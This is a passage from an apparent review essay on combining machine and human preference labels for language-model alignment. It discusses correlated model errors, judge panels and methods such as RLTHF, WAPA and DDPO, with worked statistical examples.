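The robot can measure a peak in a spectrum without the expert, but a language model can only infer what somebody wants from information about that person and from other people's choices. Its error rate is how often its answers differ from the person's, so measuring it requires the person's own answers. The machine's fine resolution is also less useful for preferences, because once a person can no longer tell two answer lengths apart, it isn't clear that there is any preference left to find.

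The model also assumes that respondents' errors are independent. If they aren't, the advice to spend the whole budget on the cheap machine can be badly wrong.

Suppose a user's favourite answer length is again 0.37. Several language models respond in the user's place, but all have learned to favour longer answers. They respond as if the favourite were 0.50, with random mistakes 20% of the time. Probabilistic bisection corrects for the mistakes and converges on 0.50, whether it asks ten models or ten thousand. More responses narrow the posterior but leave the estimate off by 0.13. The formula still counts 0.278 bits for every response, although the later ones add no new information about the user.

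The machine answers can still help if we know a limit on their shared bias. If the bias is at most 0.15, the favourite lies between 0.35 and 0.65, and five truthful answers from the user narrow it to within 0.01. The user would need seven without the machine answers, so an unlimited supply of them saves two human answers. With five dimensions, the same bias limit and a separate search for each dimension, the saving is 10 human answers out of 35.

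### How much do models share their mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares large sets of models and finds that two models often give the same wrong answer. Errors are more strongly correlated between models that are more accurate or share characteristics. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

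This measure is of little use for yes-or-no comparisons, because two wrong answers to the same question are always identical. It matters more whether models get the same questions wrong, and the figures in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggest that they often do. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

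Legal questions have correct answers, so they are only a rough guide to preferences. *LLMAdBench* (2026) is closer, since it tests how well models predict which of two answers containing advertising people prefer. A majority vote of eight models scored 47.9 and 50.4 on the benchmark's two measures, about the same as the best single model on each (48.1 and 50.3). A small model trained on human preferences did better, scoring 50.5 and 55.8.

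Shared errors limit how accurate a majority vote can be. If five models are each wrong 20% of the time independently, their majority is right on 94% of comparisons. If each model is still wrong 20% of the time, but all five get the same 15% of comparisons wrong and err independently on the rest, their majority is right on only 85%, and adding more models can't raise it above that.

Even the number of distinct models in a panel can overstate how many independent judges it has. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that judges with different names or prompts may be effectively redundant once the other judges' answers are known. Some biases are easy to measure and correct separately. *BayesJudge* (2026), for example, has each model judge every pair in both orders, and its statistical model accounts for each judge's preference for one position. But the statistical model links different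 raters' labels for an item only through a common verdict, so a mistake that the judges share could still look like part of that verdict.

### Sending the doubtful comparisons to people

People can answer some of the comparisons and a language model the rest, which saves money without relying on the language model for every label. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda and colleagues present a method that learns which comparisons to send to each, then train the final model on both kinds of labels.

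Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, choose comparisons by looking for labels that don't fit with the others. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The method works as follows:

1. A language model labels every pair, using a task description, some principles and a few examples.
2. A reward model learns from these labels. For each pair, it calculates how much better the labelled winner scores than the loser.
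3. The method sorts the pairs by this margin. A large positive margin means that the label fits the general pattern, and a negative one means that it conflicts with it.
4. The method reverses the labels with the most negative margins automatically. People label a batch of pairs starting just above these.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the machine labels that fit the pattern well. The process then starts again from the new margins.

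Xu and colleagues ran about five rounds on a quarter of each data set and used the last reward model to label the rest. People labelled 6% of the data for conversations with an assistant and 7% for summaries of forum posts. GPT-4o's labels alone were 74.7% accurate on test data for conversations and 78.8% for summaries. The reward models reached 89.6% and 88.0%, and new ones trained on the fully relabelled data reached 91.8% and 89.6%. With 6% human labels, accuracy rose 16 times as much per label as with random selection for conversations, and 5 times as much for summaries.

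Without any human labels, accuracy on conversations was still about 75% after five rounds. It also stayed near 75% when the method included human labels but did not repeat them or remove doubtful machine labels.

Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the different sets of labels and measured how often their answers beat those of a model that hadn't learned from preferences:

| Source of labels | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
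|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Surprisingly, RLTHF did better than the full set of human labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that it removes noise from those labels, which is possible, since people misclick and misread. But another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged these contests. If it tends to choose the same answers as GPT-4o, it will favour a model trained mostly on GPT-4o's labels. Having people judge the contests would settle this.

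The selection rule also relies on the general pattern in GPT-4o's labels being right. If GPT-4o consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model learns that preference, the biased labels get large positive margins, and people rarely see them. Xu and colleagues first check a sample of confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and could reveal only a major misalignment. In some low-margin pairs, neither answer is clearly better, so a person's choice between them may be close to random.

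Reversing labels that conflict with the pattern causes another problem when the labels come from many people. Someone with unusual tastes will often give correct labels that conflict with the pattern.

### Whose answers are worth paying for?

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of personas, or profiles of individual people, and a language model that predicts some personas' choices much better than others'. Its method, WAPA (welfare-aware preference acquisition), selects whose answers to collect within a limited budget.

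WAPA estimates the error in each of the base model's predictions by comparing it with the predictions of three other models. Suppose the base model gives answer A a 90% chance of being preferred, while the other models give it 30% on average. If the others are right, the expected squared error is 0.3 · 0.1² + 0.7 · 0.9² = 0.57, so this pair of answers is a good candidate to send to a person. If the others also average 90%, the estimate is only 0.09. WAPA is therefore unlikely to send a person a pair that all four models get wrong in the same way.

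The method multiplies this estimate by a weight for the persona, which the developer can raise for groups that matter most to the application. A further factor favours personas that the current labels represent poorly. It has no effect when the parameter ρ is 1, and lower values of ρ strengthen it. After each choice, WAPA updates the persona's standing and picks again. Ding and colleagues prove that this one-at-a-time selection gives the best allocation for the estimated errors, but it may not be the best if the estimates are wrong.

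In the main tests, WAPA used human answers for 20% of the comparisons. Models trained on the resulting labels closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average prediction quality between training on only machine labels and training on only true ones. Choosing the comparisons on which the base model was least certain closed 40% to 49% of the gap, and the best competing method closed 50% to 59%. The differences were small in absolute terms. WAPA led that competitor by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, so the whole gap must have been roughly one or two points.

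The priorities strongly affected whose labels WAPA bought. With ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a group containing 10% of the personas gave that group more than a third of the budget. Lowering ρ to −5 moved some of the budget back to the others. But in the two data sets Ding and colleagues checked, the trained models' average quality for any group of personas varied by no more than 0.13 points across four settings. The choice of priorities may matter more where models predict some people much less accurately than they did here.

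The "human" answers in these tests came from synthetic preference data sets. People took part only at the end, when 13 raters ranked the trained models' answers by how well they suited a persona. WAPA's average rank was 2.30 out of 4, compared with 2.31 for training on all the true labels and 2.75 for random selection. But the model trained on all the true labels came first in 38% of cases, compared with 27% for WAPA.

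### Using a small human sample to correct many machine labels

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) keep all the machine labels and estimate how far off they are. They have both people and the machine label a small sample, then use the average difference between the two sets of labels to correct the remaining machine labels. This method is closely related to prediction-powered inference, which combines a few reliable measurements with many predictions.

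Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. A machine labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer 70% of the time. On a separate random sample of 400 pairs, the machine again picks the longer answer 70% of the time, but people pick it 55% of the time. Adding this difference of −15 points to the machine's 70% on the large set gives an estimate of 55%.

The 10,000 machine labels leave the estimate at the 55% that people had already given, but they make it more precise. If people and the machine disagree on 20% of the pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the 400 human answers alone. That is about as precise as an estimate from 530 human answers. If they disagreed on only 5%, always in the same direction, the corrected estimate would be about as precise as one from 1,700. The correction works even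 with a poor machine, but it saves much human effort only when the machine is good.

Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to the training of language models. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, by minimizing a loss that measures how badly the model fits them. Their debiased version, DDPO, minimizes

average loss on the machine labels − average over the human sample of (loss with the machine's label − loss with the person's label).

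If the human sample contains different kinds of answers than the large set does, DDPO gives more weight to the pairs in the sample that resemble the large set.

The guarantee bounds how much worse the trained model can be than the best possible one. One term in the bound shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of machine labels. Another shrinks as √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is the rate at which the machine disagrees with people. Any error in the weights for different kinds of answers adds another term. The proof requires that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the class of models contains the best one, and that every kind of answer has some chance of appearing in the human sample.

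The disagreement rate can't be small if people are inconsistent. Even a machine that copied a person's choice probabilities exactly, but chose independently, would disagree with that person 32% of the time on a pair where the person picks the better answer 80% of the time. Near a tie, they would disagree about half the time. Some of the disagreement that the bound attributes to the machine is therefore human noise, which a better machine couldn't remove.

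Xia and colleagues also offer DIPO, a version that estimates preference probabilities directly, without the Bradley–Terry formula. They prove that it reaches the best possible precision when there are far more machine labels than human ones. The proof also assumes that the estimated preference probabilities become exact as the data grow, so it doesn't cover cases where a bias persists. The correction still removes such a bias when the human sample is representative, but the result may no longer be as precise as possible.

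### What the tests of the correction leave open

In the main tests, Xia and colleagues randomly reversed 40% of the labels and then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. On summaries, ordinary DPO trained on the mixed labels beat the reference answers 65.0% of the time, compared with 78.8% for DDPO and 80.4% for DPO trained only on true labels. On conversations, the figures were 55.3%, 67.1% and 68.0%, respectively.

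These are large gains, but more data would fix errors from random reversals anyway. Labels with a 40% error rate also carry little information, at most 0.029 bits each, so the 80 uncorrected labels in every 100 pairs supply at most 2.3 bits, while the 20 true labels can supply up to 20 bits. Training on the true labels alone might have done about as well as DDPO, but Xia and colleagues don't report that comparison.

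They also ran tests with errors from an actual model. In one, a small language model labelled conversations and a larger one stood in for the human. Their labels matched on only 62% of the pairs. DDPO raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the larger model labelled everything. This bias is more realistic, but both the "human" and the judge were language models.

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a budget between asking people for exact values and asking them for cheaper judgments about which of two machine guesses is closer. Their method, PCAL (preference-calibrated active learning), calculates which kind of answer to collect for each item. They find that without a meaningful share of exact values, the estimate can stay wrong however much data it uses.

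Suppose one model estimates that a user puts a weight of 0.5 on safety, another estimates 0.6, and the true weight is 0.3. The user says that 0.5 is closer, which shows only that the weight is below 0.55. A user with a weight of 0.1 would have given the same answer. Bisection doesn't need exact values from the user because the questioner can change the options after every answer, but here both estimates are already fixed.

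### Checking the labels that look right

Targeting the questions sent to people can bias a statistical correction based on their answers. RLTHF sends people the pairs on which the machine is probably wrong, so the human sample overstates the machine's error rate. A correction that treats this sample as random would be too large.

The solution is to give every pair some chance of human review and weight each answer by the number of labels it represents. Suppose a method flags 50 of 1,000 machine labels as suspicious. People check all 50 and find 30 mistakes. They also check 50 of the other 950 labels at random and find 2 mistakes. Each of those random checks represents 19 labels, so the estimate is 30 + 2 · 19 = 68 mistakes, or 6.8%. Treating all 100 checks as a random sample would give 32%. Checking only the flagged labels would miss more than half of the estimated mistakes, including any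 from a bias shared by all the models, since those labels would seem fine.

Researchers are starting to build such weighting into adaptive methods. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most earlier work that combines model judges with human feedback assumes that the sampling doesn't depend on previous answers. The paper's method for ranking language models uses earlier answers to choose the next pair to compare, and its statistical conclusions stay valid even if its model of people's preferences is wrong. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* describes an earlier method that passes a comparison on when the model judge isn't confident enough, and sets a target for how often the accepted judgments agree with people.

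When mistakes are rare, it takes many random checks to estimate their number precisely. In the example, the estimate of 38 mistakes among the unflagged labels has a standard error of about 26. Halving that error would take 200 random checks, four times the number needed for the suspicious labels.
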